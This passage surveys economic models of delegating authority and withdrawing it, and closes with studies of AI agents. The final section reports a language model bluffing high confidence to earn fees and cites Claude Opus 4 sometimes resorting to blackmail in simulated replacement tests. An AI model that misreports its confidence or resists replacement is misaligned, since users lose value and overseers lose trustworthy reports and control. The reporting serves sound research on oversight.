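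Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) applies this to the mail-order catalogue of the American retailer Sears. The catalogue had once brought in a large part of the company's revenue, and its division had gained more power every year. By the early 1990s the catalogue was losing a lot of money, and analysts had argued for years that Sears should move its resources to the shops. The case fits the model but doesn't test it, since a company may also keep a failing division because it misjudges the market or wants to avoid redundancies.

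### Decisions that change the chance of a takeover

Martellini and Menzio (2023), in *A Delegation Approach to Regulating Hiring Discrimination*, study a labour market authority that regulates a firm biased against one group of applicants. In their basic model, one applicant from that group arrives each round, and only the firm can judge the applicant's quality, x. Hiring the applicant is worth x to the authority but only x − η to the firm, where η measures the firm's bias. The authority can't use monetary incentives, but it can commit to a rule.

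Here the firm gains future discretion by hiring and uses it up by turning applicants away. Suppose quality is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and η is 0.4. The authority wants the firm to hire everyone above 0, but a firm free to choose as it liked would hire only those above 0.4. If hiring an applicant improves the firm's future by 0.3 compared with rejecting them, the firm will hire anyone above 0.1.

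Each hire reduces the risk that the authority will take over and lets the firm apply standards closer to its own. Each rejection does the opposite. Once the firm's prospects fall below a threshold, the authority uses a lottery to decide whether to take over hiring permanently or leave the firm in charge with its prospects restored to the threshold.

After a takeover, the authority hires every applicant from the group, and a firm with a bias of 0.4 then loses an average of 0.4 per round. If the firm's prospects have fallen to −0.1 per round and the threshold is 0, the authority therefore takes over with a probability of 25%. The authority hires everyone because this punishes the firm more harshly than hiring no one would. It leaves the authority no worse off, since the average applicant in this model is worth zero to it.

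Martellini and Menzio prove that the authority is certain to take over eventually. A firm that keeps hiring approaches full discretion, but the authority always retains some influence over the firm's decisions. A long enough run of rejections will therefore bring the firm back to the lottery, and a takeover is permanent.

### Combining an account with audits

A principal that can investigate a project at some cost doesn't have to rely on the agent's account alone. In Malenko (2018), *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, a division manager privately sees investment projects as they arrive at random times. The manager benefits from every dollar invested, whatever the project's quality, so the manager wants to spend too much. Headquarters can commit to a rule and can audit a project to learn its true quality.

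The best arrangement, under certain conditions, works as follows:

1. Headquarters gives the manager a spending account and tops it up over time.
2. The manager pays for smaller projects from the account without asking permission.
3. If a project deserves an investment above a set threshold, the manager passes it to headquarters, which audits it.
4. If the audit confirms the manager's claim, headquarters pays for the whole project and leaves the account unchanged. If it doesn't, headquarters punishes the manager.

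Like the account in the earlier example, this one grows at a rate that reflects how much the manager discounts the future. A manager who values every dollar of spending equally therefore gains nothing by spending too early, and is willing to spend when headquarters would want.

Headquarters audits only large projects because an audit costs the same whatever the project's size, while charging a project to the account costs more the larger the project is. A large charge leaves the manager with too little for good projects later. Suppose an audit costs 5, and charging a project to the account costs headquarters 2 in lost opportunities for a project of 20 and 8 for a project of 60. Headquarters should then audit only the larger project, even if the account has enough money to pay for it.

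Malenko also considers less favourable conditions. If headquarters has several kinds of audit, it uses the more accurate and expensive ones for larger projects and shares the cost of medium-sized projects with the division. If headquarters can observe how projects turn out, it should base the rate at which it tops up the account on the manager's results.

### Why the models end differently

| Model | Can the principal commit? | Can the parties use money? | What happens to the agent's authority |
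|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Hörner | Yes | No | Permanent grant or permanent denial |
| Lipnowski and Ramos | No | No | Inevitable loss of autonomy |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Permanent full discretion, restriction or loss |
| Martellini and Menzio | Yes | No | Certain, permanent takeover |
| Malenko | Yes | The manager can receive money but not pay it | Discretion over smaller projects varies with the account |

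Commitment explains most of the difference between Guo and Hörner's result and Lipnowski and Ramos's. Martellini and Menzio describe the two models as having the same environment except for commitment. A planner that can bind itself can reward restraint by promising a permanent grant. The agent wouldn't believe that promise from a principal that can't bind itself, because the principal would eventually prefer a freeze.

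Li and colleagues' principal can't commit either, but it has a worse alternative. In the example, an entrenched agent still earns it 1 per round, whereas breaking the promise would end all cooperation and leave it with nothing. In the 2014 draft, the principal could also choose a safe project without the agent, which would earn more than the agent's favourite. But the agent leaves for good after a broken promise, so the principal would gain only once. At a discount factor of 0.9, the principal keeps its promise as long as the agent's favourite earns at least a tenth as much as the safe project. An agent is therefore more likely to become entrenched where a firm would struggle without that agent.

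Payments can make the account unnecessary. Guo and Hörner point out that the planner could instead charge the agent a price between the low and the high value. In the account example, a manager who had to pay 2 for each project would fund only the good ones. In the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues, the agent could pay 2 per round for the right to decide and get 1 back whenever it chose the principal's favourite. If the parties are patient enough, this arrangement can continue indefinitely without anyone losing authority. But the agent must be able to afford the payments, and if it has no money of its own, the principal can do no better by offering cash than by offering discretion.

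Martellini and Menzio's result has another cause, since the principal in their model can commit and still never grants permanent discretion. They attribute the difference to the range of possible project qualities. The agent can reach full discretion in a finite number of steps if projects are only good or bad, but if quality varies continuously, the principal can keep relaxing the agent's standards by ever smaller amounts.

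In Malenko's model, a manager pays for smaller projects from an account, while headquarters audits large projects and separately funds those that pass. A manager with a low balance has to cut back on smaller projects until headquarters tops up the account, but can still get a large project funded.

### Agents that are unlucky in their opportunities

A budget can penalise an agent for the opportunities it happened to get. In the account example, a manager whose first three projects are all good will fund them all, as the firm would want, and then lose authority for nine rounds. The chance of this is 2.7%, and the firm will miss an average of 2.7 good projects during the freeze. The withdrawal is a mistake even though the firm has correctly recorded what the manager did. Every manager in the example has reason to fund only good projects, so the firm shouldn't treat an empty account as evidence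 of dishonesty when it decides whom to promote or replace.

In other models, an agent can lose authority because it has too few good opportunities. In Li and colleagues' model, the agent loses power if the principal's favourite project is rarely available. In Martellini and Menzio's, a firm loses control of hiring if it meets a long run of poor applicants.

Early luck also has lasting effects, because the balance earns interest. If a manager funds only good projects, a balance of 3 stays the same on average, a higher balance tends to grow, and a lower one tends to shrink. Li and colleagues likewise find that chance events early in the relationship determine whether the agent ends up with full discretion or very little. They suggest this may explain why similar firms organise themselves differently for many years.

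The problem is smaller for patient agents, because luck evens out over more rounds. The discounted number of good projects a manager will meet has a standard deviation of 35% of its average at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 11% at 0.99. The problem is larger if good projects come in runs. If each good project had an 80% chance of being followed by another, the chance that the first three would all be good would rise from 2.7% to 19%. Guo and Hörner similarly find that the planner's rule works less well when the agent's needs change more slowly.

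They suggest that their approach could help nurses decide which patients' alarms to answer, since patients value a nurse's time even when they don't need it. The objection is particularly serious here, because a patient who had already had several real emergencies would have the smallest remaining entitlement, and a hospital could hardly ignore the next alarm for that reason.

A principal can't solve the problem by excusing agents that say they were unlucky, because every agent would say so. Liu (2026), in *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review*, shows how this can lead a principal to be hardest on the best projects after a bad result. A principal funds a project twice, with a review in between, and commits in advance to how the funding will depend on the agent's report and the review. The agent knows the project's quality and always wants more funding. In Liu's main example, quality is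 equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and is also the probability of a good review. Ideally, the principal would make its funding in each period equal to the quality. Solving this example gives the following amounts for two projects:

| Project quality | Initial funding | After a good review | After a bad review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

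The better project has only a 10% chance of a bad review, but after one it gets less funding than the weaker project would. This cut keeps the agent with the weaker project honest. That agent expects total funding of 0.88 whether it tells the truth or claims a quality of 0.9. If the principal gave the better project 0.36 after a bad review as well, the agent with the weaker project could expect 0.99 by lying.

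A larger opening balance would protect more unlucky managers, but it would also let managers fund more weak projects. The firm could instead let a manager with an empty account ask for an audit, as Malenko's manager does for large projects. If the audit confirms that the project is good, the firm funds it without charging the account. In the example, this would be worthwhile if the audit costs less than 10 and the firm penalises false claims heavily enough to deter managers from submitting weak projects.

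The firm can also make the alternatives easier to see, for instance by having staff enter every proposal in a shared register before the manager chooses. In the 2014 draft by Li and colleagues, a principal that can see which projects are available never has to punish a sufficiently patient agent, because the threat of punishment deters deviation and the principal cannot mistake bad luck for it.

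## Withdrawal when outcomes cannot be verified

A register of rejected proposals helps only if the firm can tell which proposal was better. Suppose a consultant recommends one of two suppliers each month, and the firm never learns how the other supplier would have performed. Proper research takes effort worth 0.5 to the consultant, but the firm can't tell a researched recommendation from a guess by reading it.

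### Why no withdrawal rule deters a deviation that leaves no trace

A withdrawal rule can respond only to what the principal observes. If every possible record is as likely from a consultant who guesses as from one who does the research, any rule will remove both equally often. The chance of withdrawal after a deviation, q, then equals the chance after compliance, f. The right-hand side of the deterrence condition, g ≤ δ(q − f)V, is therefore zero, and the rule deters nobody who gains from deviating.

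Greater patience doesn't help, because a higher δ still multiplies zero. Higher pay raises V and a stricter rule raises q and f together, so neither helps. Bonuses and fines based on the same record fail for the same reason. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture at MIT, gives a parallel result for a seller that can invest in quality. If customers' signals are uninformative, the only equilibrium has no investment.

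This result does not apply to the discretion accounts in the previous section, because the firm could see whether the manager had funded a project, even though it couldn't judge the project. The consultant makes one recommendation a month either way, so the firm has nothing to charge to an account.

### Cases that only look unverifiable

The argument holds only if q and f are exactly equal. If guessing lowered the share of satisfactory deliveries from 90% to just 89%, a long enough review could deter a sufficiently patient consultant from guessing. But under a rule based on single bad deliveries, a careful consultant would lose an average of 5 per round to mistaken withdrawals, five times the value of the authority if it is worth 1 per round.

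Evidence may also arrive late. If the firm always discovered a guess, but only after some delay, the consultant would be in the same position as an agent awaiting a scheduled audit. The threat of withdrawal would therefore deter guessing for delays of up to 21 rounds at δ = 0.95, and up to 109 at δ = 0.99. It can't deter guessing if the evidence arrives only after the consultant has left.

Sometimes the principal can check a few rounds without the agent being able to tell which ones. Schneider (2012), in *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, studied car repairs by sending a test vehicle on undercover visits to garages. A garage that can't recognise the test vehicle has to treat every customer as a possible test. The firm could likewise ask its consultant about suppliers whose performance it already knows. Such tests work like random audits, so they need only be a small share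 of the work, though the firm would need twice as many if the consultant could recognise half of them.

The firm could also give two consultants the same question. Suppose each is right 90% of the time after research and 80% after guessing, and their errors are independent. They disagree 18% of the time if both do the research and 26% if one of them guesses, so disagreement is evidence of guessing even if the firm never learns who was right. But two consultants who always named the cheaper supplier would never disagree, and their record would look better than that of two careful ones. The comparison therefore works only if the consultants can't coordinate on an easy answer.

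Finally, some agents comply without any threat because they gain nothing by deviating. A principal can sometimes arrange this. For example, a mechanic who charges a fixed fee for diagnosis and leaves the repair to somebody else earns nothing by inventing a fault. A fixed fee would also remove the consultant's reward for a biased answer, but the consultant could still save effort by skipping the research.

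### Judgements that the agent cannot check

The principal may know how good the work was when the agent does not. When a manager gives an opinion of a consultant's report, for example, the consultant can't tell whether that opinion is sincere. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2005) studies this situation over many rounds.

Suppose the manager privately finds 90% of researched reports good, but only 80% of guesses. Research takes effort that the consultant values at 0.5 and reduces the chance of a bad rating by 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a bad rating leaves the consultant at least 5 worse off than a good one. If the firm received that 5, by saving a bonus or keeping a deposit, it would have reason to call every report bad. The firm must be equally well off either way for its rating to be honest, so the consultant must lose 5 that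 nobody else gains.

A consultant who always does the research still gets a bad rating 10% of the time, so this arrangement wastes an average of 0.5 per round. In general, the waste is g × f/(q − f), where f and q are now the chances of a bad rating with and without research. This equals the expected loss from mistaken withdrawal calculated earlier, but here the firm can't avoid the loss by fining the agent and keeping the money, because that would make the firm's ratings worthless.

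In 2003, the economist Bentley MacLeod analysed a single round of this kind in which the firm pays out the same amount whatever the rating, but the worker receives less after a bad one. Neither side gets the difference, an arrangement economists call burning money. Fuchs mentions baseball teams that fine their players but give the proceeds to charity. MacLeod meant the burned money mainly as shorthand for the losses from conflict, such as people leaving or working badly for a while. Lang (2023) summarises the earlier research as showing that, without payments to third parties, contracts fail to motivate workers whom only the employer can judge.

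The firm might try to recover the waste by selling the forfeited money in advance. An insurer would pay 0.5 per round for the right to receive 5 after every bad rating. But the insurer would then profit from bad ratings and could offer the firm a share of the money for giving more of them.

In a continuing relationship, withdrawal can take the place of burning money because it ends an arrangement that was worth something. But the firm must not profit from it. In one of Fuchs's contracts, the firm pays a fixed wage equal to the average value of the work, so it neither gains nor loses by dismissing the agent and has no reason to lie about the work. The firm would be tempted to find fault with a good report if a cheaper consultant were available, or to overlook a bad one if finding a replacement were expensive.

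### When to withhold feedback

Jonathan Levin, who first analysed the problem without an end date, assumed in 2003 that the firm reveals its rating after every round. Fuchs shows that revealing every rating is generally wasteful, especially when the parties are patient. The firm does better if it withholds its ratings during a review period and considers withdrawal only if all of them were bad. It then wastes 0.5 once per period instead of once per round. The invoice firm reduced its waste in the same way by judging decisions in groups.

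The saving is easiest to understand in a contract with a fixed end date and no discounting. For one month's work, the consultant forfeits 5 if the report is bad, which happens to a careful consultant one time in ten. For three months' work, the consultant forfeits 500 if all three reports are bad, which happens one time in a thousand. The expected loss is 0.5 in both cases, but the second contract motivates three months of research. For ten months, the forfeit would have to be 5 billion. When the penalty is withdrawal instead of money, the agent can lose no more than the future relationship is worth, which limits how long a review can be.

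As with the groups of invoices, feedback would ruin the three-month contract, because one good rating would remove the threat for the remaining months. Fuchs proves that if the parties do not discount the future, any informative message makes the best contract unworkable. If they do discount it, the firm can reveal a little.

In a relationship without an end date, the firm can't fully conceal its opinion of the agent, because an agent that still has its authority can infer that its record isn't yet bad enough for withdrawal. The agent may even deviate to learn something about the firm's opinion. Under Fuchs's best contract, the decision to dismiss can depend on the whole history of ratings. *A Foundation for Efficiency Wage Contracts* (2018) obtains a simpler rule by restricting which equilibria count as plausible. Under this rule, the firm issues occasional pass-or-fail reports, each based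 only on the work since the last one, and motivates the agent purely by the threat of dismissal.

Fuchs cites surveys in which only 5% of workers reported commissions or piece rates, and 25% reported bonuses based on a subjective assessment. These figures fit a theory in which fixed wages and silence about performance are best, but employers have many other reasons to pay fixed wages. The model also leaves out the most common purpose of feedback, helping people improve. Its agent already knows how to do the work and decides only whether to make the effort. A firm with inexperienced agents would have to weigh the value of teaching them against the weaker threat that comes with feedback.

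### Keeping the principal honest

An agent's own opinion of its work can deter the principal from lying about its evaluation. *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod and Tan, 2016) describes two kinds of contract. In the first, the principal states its evaluation and the agent then responds with its own information. The agent's pay depends only on the principal's evaluation, while its response serves to punish a principal that lied. In the second, the agent speaks first and its statement also affects its own pay, so it has a reason to distort what it reports. MacLeod and Tan find that contracts of the second kind, which they associate with experts such as physicians and financial advisers, are much harder to design.

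Bhaskar and Wiseman show that the arrangements in the earlier literature rely on the firm being exactly indifferent between keeping and dismissing the agent. If small, unpredictable changes in circumstances make the firm slightly prefer one or the other, those arrangements no longer sustain constant effort. Some effort becomes possible again if both sides state their evaluations at the same time after each round, and the agent's self-evaluation is essential to this.

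Fuchs offers another solution for a firm with two agents. If the firm promises in advance that exactly one of them will get a prize, it can't save money by lying about who did better. Suppose two consultants compete for a larger contract, and the firm draws lots if it rates them equally. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both do the research. If one guesses instead, its chance falls to 45%, so a prize worth 10 is just enough to justify effort worth 0.5. The loser's 10 goes to the winner, so nothing is wasted. But this works only if the firm has no favourite, and a consultant could improve its chances by sabotaging the other.

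### Services whose necessity the client never learns

A motorist can see that a mechanic has replaced the engine, but may never learn whether the car needed a new one. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that in this situation the threat of losing customers can make an honest mechanic do the wrong repairs, until nobody hires the mechanic.

Motorists arrive one at a time, and each decides whether to hire the mechanic. Half of all cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. For illustration, the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist and the wrong one is worth −2. A good mechanic cares about the motorist and receives the same payoffs. A bad mechanic replaces every engine. Future motorists see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not which ones the cars needed.

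If there were only one motorist, a good mechanic would simply do the right repair. The trouble comes from the record. An honest mechanic replaces half of all engines and a bad one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. A single tune-up proves that the mechanic is good. If 10% of mechanics are bad, and good ones always do the right repair, the odds develop like this:

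| New engines so far, with no tune-up | Chance that the mechanic is bad | Motorist's expected payoff from hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 18% | 0.73 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.54 |
| 3 | 47% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 78% | −0.17 |

The table assumes honest repairs, but that assumption fails, starting from the bottom:

1. After five new engines in a row, nobody hires the mechanic.
2. A good mechanic who has replaced four therefore can't afford a fifth. If the next car needs an engine, replacing it brings a payoff of 1 now and nothing afterwards. A needless tune-up costs 2 now but proves that the mechanic is good, and at δ = 0.9 the future business is worth 9. The mechanic does the tune-up.
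3. The next motorist can work this out. A good mechanic with four engines on record will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a bad one will replace the engine whatever it needs. Either is right only half the time, so hiring brings −0.5 on average, and the motorist stays away.
4. Now four engines are enough to end the business, so a good mechanic who has replaced three will avoid a fourth. Motorists foresee this as well, and the argument repeats until the very first motorist refuses to hire.

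If the share of bad mechanics were reduced to 1%, the argument would only need more steps. The eighth engine replacement in a row would drive customers away, and the reasoning would work backward from there.

The problem is worse when the mechanic is patient. With these payoffs, a good mechanic sacrifices the current motorist for the sake of future business only if δ is above 0.75. In Wolitzky's version of the theorem, nobody ever hires the mechanic when δ is above this level, provided that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. The proof covers mechanics who only sometimes do the right repair. It uses the highest level of suspicion at which anyone would still hire. Near that level, one more engine replacement would stop motorists from hiring, so a good mechanic would rather do a tune-up. Without the condition that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, they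 may hire occasionally, but the gains to both sides shrink towards zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

Unlike the consultant's record, this record is informative about the mechanic's type. It fails because the mechanic can improve it by doing the wrong repair. If motorists never looked at the record, a good mechanic would have no reason to do anything but the right repair, and motorists would be better off, each gaining 0.85 on average.

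Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, identify the two conditions behind this result. Clients can choose not to take part, and anything the agent might do to attract them could be mistaken for a sign of a bad agent. In the example, the problem disappears if more than a third of all mechanics do the right repair as a matter of principle, whatever it does to their business. But if both principled and bad mechanics are rare, Wolitzky reports, the principled ones must be vastly more common than the bad ones to make a difference. Their existence doesn't stop an ordinary good mechanic from wanting to do one needless tune-up to prove he is good.

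The conclusion also depends on motorists never finding out which repair their car needed. If a car that needed a new engine broke down a month after a tune-up, and the owner told others, doing tune-ups would no longer be an easy way for the mechanic to appear honest.

### Whether a lasting relationship helps

Each motorist in this model visits once, so none will accept a loss to help later customers learn about the mechanic, though a company with a fleet of cars might. Ely and Välimäki find that the losses can be avoided in models where all parties have long-run objectives. Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022), in *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, find that a lasting relationship may not be enough to avoid them.

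In one model, a principal decides in each period whether to keep using an expert, such as a scientist who proposes drug trials. A good expert sometimes has a good idea, which always succeeds, and sometimes a risky one, which usually fails. A bad expert has neither. The principal sees successes and failures, but not how promising an idea looked beforehand. Acting takes no money or effort from the expert, and both types want to keep their position for as long as possible.

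For example, suppose that in any month a good expert has a 20% chance of a good idea and a 50% chance of a risky one, which succeeds one time in ten. The principal gains 1 from a success, loses 1 from a failure, and pays 0.1 per month to keep the expert. If the principal knew the expert was good, the expert could safely ignore the risky ideas and would earn the principal 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 per month, which is worth 1 in total at a discount factor of δ = 0.9.

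An unproven expert about to lose its position would try the risky projects too. In a one-month trial, even an expert that is almost certainly good has a 25% chance of success and a 45% chance of failure. Each success is worth 1.9 to the principal, including the value of working with a proven expert from the next month on. The trial is therefore worth 0.25 × 1.9 − 0.45 − 0.1, or about −0.08, so the principal would not hire the expert unless the principal could discourage some of the risky projects.

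Deb and colleagues prove that in such cases the principal never hires the expert at all, if a newly proven expert can expect at least some further work. The result holds however patient the expert is and however small the doubt about its type. A principal that looks ahead can tolerate failures for longer than a motorist would, but at some point the expected successes no longer justify waiting. The expert then has one last chance to prove itself and gambles on anything that might succeed. Since the principal foresees this, it would end the relationship earlier, which makes that earlier point the last chance, and so on back to the start, as with the mechanic. If the principal lost only 0.5 from a failure, the one-month trial would be worth about 0.15, and the principal could tolerate the gambling.

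The principal and the expert can make the relationship work by agreeing to end it as soon as the expert has proved to be good. The expert then gains nothing by proving itself, so it has no reason to gamble. Deb and colleagues use this to defend term limits for politicians, which work in their model because even proven politicians have to leave. A serious drawback is that the principal gives up the expert just when it is most valuable. Both sides would also want to cancel the agreement at that point, and it helps only if they don't.

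A long-lived client who is unsure how much the adviser knows may also fail to prevent a breakdown. *Bad reputation due to incompetent expert* (2025) finds that an uninformed adviser's concern for its reputation never benefits the client and can destroy the market if it is strong enough.

### Work that someone corrects before it is scored

In many firms, a reviewer corrects an agent's work before anyone measures its quality. The firm can verify the final result but cannot tell from it what the agent contributed. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking and argues that a principal should base an AI agent's authority on its performance before correction, not on the corrected work that the user sees.

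Suppose a reviewer at the invoice firm catches 70% of the agent's errors. The firm could count three different things, and each tells it something about the agent at a different speed:

| What the firm counts | Careful agent | Careless agent | Average rounds before a careless agent's likelihood ratio reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, before correction | 10% | 20% | 104 |
| Errors that the reviewer corrects | 7% | 14% | 155 |
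| Errors that remain after correction | 3% | 6% | 382 |

A perfect reviewer would correct every error by either agent, so the final results would carry no information about the agent's conduct. The same would happen if the reviewer worked harder on a careless agent's invoices until they met the same standard as everyone else's. In both cases q equals f for any rule based on final results, and the impossibility argument applies even though the firm can verify every outcome.

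Counting corrections is a better measure, but the count depends on the reviewer's conduct as well as the agent's. If a careless agent gets 20% of invoices wrong and the reviewer catches only 35% of those errors, the reviewer corrects 7% of invoices. A careful agent with a diligent reviewer could produce the same figure.

In Azevedo's main example, an agent has a raw score of 0.667, and a corrector catches 70% of its errors, which brings the delivered quality to 0.90. The ratio of the two, 1.35, is the "masking index", which Azevedo takes to mean that the system looks 35% more competent than it is. Part of that gap arises because old evidence fades towards zero in the raw score, as if the agent had shown no competence. The agent's underlying success rate is 80%. If that rate replaced the raw score, the same corrector would bring the delivered quality to 94%, and the index would be about 1.18.

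A principal who sees good results may reduce the review that produced them. If the invoice firm saw that 94% of its payments were correct and dismissed the reviewer as unnecessary, the figure would fall to 80%. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy based on corrected performance alone gave agents 36% too much authority. The problem grew when agents passed corrected work to one another, with the masking index rising from 1.77 for the first agent in a chain to 2.20 for the fifth.

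Corrected performance is still the right measure for deciding whether the agent and its reviewer together are good enough. Azevedo gives a formula for how much review this takes. If the agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of errors and the firm wants 80% of results to be right, the reviewer has to check at least 85% of the output. Checking everything would raise the figure to only 84%, so a firm that needed 90% shouldn't delegate the task without a better agent, a better reviewer or a narrower task.

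To measure the agent's raw performance, the principal can score a sample of its work before review, or run a separate evaluation alongside the normal process. Someone has to establish the right answers, but only for the sample. As with audits, the agent must not know which items are in the sample.

Azevedo's evidence comes from simulations built on the theory's own assumptions and from a reconstructed software project, not from a working organisation. The simulated agents don't respond to being corrected. A real agent that knows a reviewer will catch most of its errors may take less care, so its work before review could be worse than if it had no reviewer.

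### Delegating without a useful record

A principal that can't obtain evidence may still gain by delegating if it limits what the agent can do. Suppose the firm gains 20 by leaving a decision to an honest agent and loses 80 by leaving it to a self-interested one. Delegation is worthwhile if fewer than one in five agents are self-interested. Long service without incident doesn't change this calculation or justify raising the agent's limits if a self-interested agent would have the same record, as the agent that waited for a large bribe did. Low limits also reduce temptation, since an agent with some scruples may refuse a bribe of 5 but accept one of 500.

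The firm can also divide the work and delegate only the part it can check. The consultant could collect prices and delivery records, which the firm can verify by phoning a few suppliers, while a manager chooses the supplier. The firm loses the consultant's judgement but can again use the threat of withdrawal. If the consultant kept both tasks, the checks might lead them to spend more effort on collecting prices and less on choosing a supplier.

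Otherwise, the decision that matters is whom to appoint. If 90% of conscientious consultants and 30% of the rest would pass a certain test, passing it triples the odds that a candidate is conscientious. A firm that thought this 50% likely before the test should think it 75% likely afterwards, and later months of unverifiable advice wouldn't change that estimate. The firm should therefore spend more on selection than one that can correct its mistakes as it goes. But candidates know when they are being tested and may work hard only for the occasion, so the firm should also judge their motives by facts they can't easily arrange, such as whether they have ever taken money from either supplier.

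## Withdrawing authority from AI agents

The threat of withdrawal works on a clerk because the clerk wants to keep the job. An AI agent, which is a language model that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a payment system, may not care about keeping its job and may not remember the last invoice. It may also violate two of the theory's assumptions: that it will be the same agent in the next round, and that it will stop when the principal withdraws its authority.

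### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. In the main experiment, a finished task is worth 1 to the user. She can do it herself, which takes effort equivalent to losing 0.50, or pay the agent 0.10 to try. The agent privately learns whether its chance of success is 85% or 15%, then reports high or low confidence. She benefits from delegating if the chance of success is above 60%.

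Some agents always report honestly, while strategic ones report whatever earns them the most in fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy and a less able one only 20%. The user doesn't know which kind of agent she has, and only if she delegates a task does she find out whether the agent can do it.

Honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would attribute each failure to bad luck. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed.

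Bluffing becomes risky once the user expects some of it. If one failure would end her trust, a bluff earns a fee now but has an 85% chance of losing the next one. A strategic agent therefore always bluffs unless the next round matters at least 1.18 times as much to it as the present one. The next round can matter more because it stands for the rest of the relationship. An agent that cares more about the future than this still bluffs some of the time, at a rate that depends only on the user's beliefs. Making the agent more patient instead changes how often she forgives a failure. Claiming low confidence on an easy task, the opposite distortion, can benefit the agent only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

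Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the role of a strategic and able agent. They told the model its true chance of success, what the user believed about it, and how much each round counted, then collected about 4,000 first-round reports. The model claimed high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The table covers cases where the user starts out trusting the agent enough to act on a high report.

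| Weight of the current round | Bluffing when trust would survive a failure | Theory | Bluffing when a failure would end trust | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| 25% | 64% | 100% | 59% | 57% |
| 45% | 58% | 100% | 53% | 57% |
| 65% | 75% | 100% | 69% | 100% |

The model bluffed more when the current round counted most, so the future affected its reports. But it bluffed about as often when a failure would lose it the user's trust as when it wouldn't. Its own estimates may explain this. In cases where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance that she would at 68% on average. Even when its reputation was safe, it expected to earn less than half the fee in the next round.

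The wording of the question also mattered. When Arghal and colleagues asked only for a report, bluffing rose by 10 percentage points from the lowest weight on the current round to the highest. The rise was 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero, when they also asked the model to predict the user's response, and 22 points when they told it to work through the effects on both rounds. A principal therefore can't assume that a model has a stable discount factor.

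### What false confidence costs the user

Delegating an easy task leaves the user 0.25 better off than doing it herself, while delegating a hard one leaves her 0.45 worse off. If agents report honestly, an able agent is therefore worth 0.20 per task to her and a less able one 0.05. If they instead bluff on 56% of hard tasks and she takes their reports at face value, the able agent is worth about 0.15 per task and the less able one leaves her 0.15 worse off.

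Arghal and colleagues calculate that such a user loses 68% of what she could gain from honest agents, over both rounds and the full range of beliefs they tested. Knowing exactly how the agent misreports would recover only 29% of this loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. If every agent were strategic, a trusting user would do better without agents unless at least 64% of them were able.

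The 68% figure is partly theoretical. The model supplied only first-round reports, and the published totals match those of an agent that always bluffs in the second round, as the theory predicts. The figure also depends on an assumption that, on average across the cases, half of the agents are strategic.

The distortion carried over to real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chance of success. Asked directly, it was already overconfident, averaging 82% confidence and 73% accuracy. The game doubled that gap. Answers it gave with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time within it.

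The experiment tested one model, instructed to maximise its fees, with a simulated user. It shows what a model does when it has that aim, but not how many deployed agents have it.

### Making the future matter to an agent

Su (2026) argues in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that the discount factor δ of a long-lived AI agent depends on the software around the model. An agent that keeps its memory, account and record from task to task has something to lose. If the principal erases them, δ is effectively zero.

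In Su's model, the agent keeps working hard if δ is at least the extra payoff from one round of shirking divided by the whole payoff from that round. In the invoice example this is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, the same figure as when a firm is assumed to notice every deviation and never withdraw authority by mistake. Su's proof relies on the same assumption, although diligent agents in the model sometimes fail. For a firm that sees only whether decisions are right or wrong, the required δ was 0.91.

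Neither of Su's two studies tests the condition. In the simulation, bonuses were large enough to motivate the agent without future rewards, and removing those rewards changed the return on computing costs by only 0.1%. Su says the most important next experiment is a test with weaker bonuses and checks.

The other study gave two real models 60 tasks, such as scheduling meetings and answering questions from documents. Some prompts included a warning that the agent's "bonus and continued employment" depended on success. With a small model and a fixed budget, the success rate was 90% without the warning and 87% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Assigning valuable tasks to a stronger model, checking the answers and allowing a second attempt raised the success rate to 100%.

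This is evidence against relying on threats written into prompts. It is weaker evidence about the effects of actually withdrawing authority, because no agent lost any authority and three of the four kinds of task were too easy for the warning to improve the results.

A threat that influences an agent can also make it behave worse. Su notes that an agent with a valuable future has a reason to protect that future. The Jerusalem Post reported that in simulated tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests.

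### When withdrawal only limits harm

If an agent gives no weight to later rounds, the right-hand side of the deterrence condition, δ(q − f)V, is zero. Withdrawal then works only by stopping the agent from doing more harm, as with the clerk who could never do better than 80%.

Several of the earlier problems don't arise, because such an agent doesn't coast after a good start, gamble when its record is poor, or behave well while it waits for a large bribe. Its record is ordinary statistical evidence, and the firm can forgive a bad result without weakening anyone's incentives. But suspending the agent for 400 rounds achieves nothing by itself, because the agent is unchanged when it returns.

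The firm can then base its decision on costs. In the earlier example, replacing a permanently careless agent with a careful one was worth 500. If switching to another model costs 20, the firm should switch once the chance of carelessness exceeds about 4%, unless waiting for more evidence is worth the risk.

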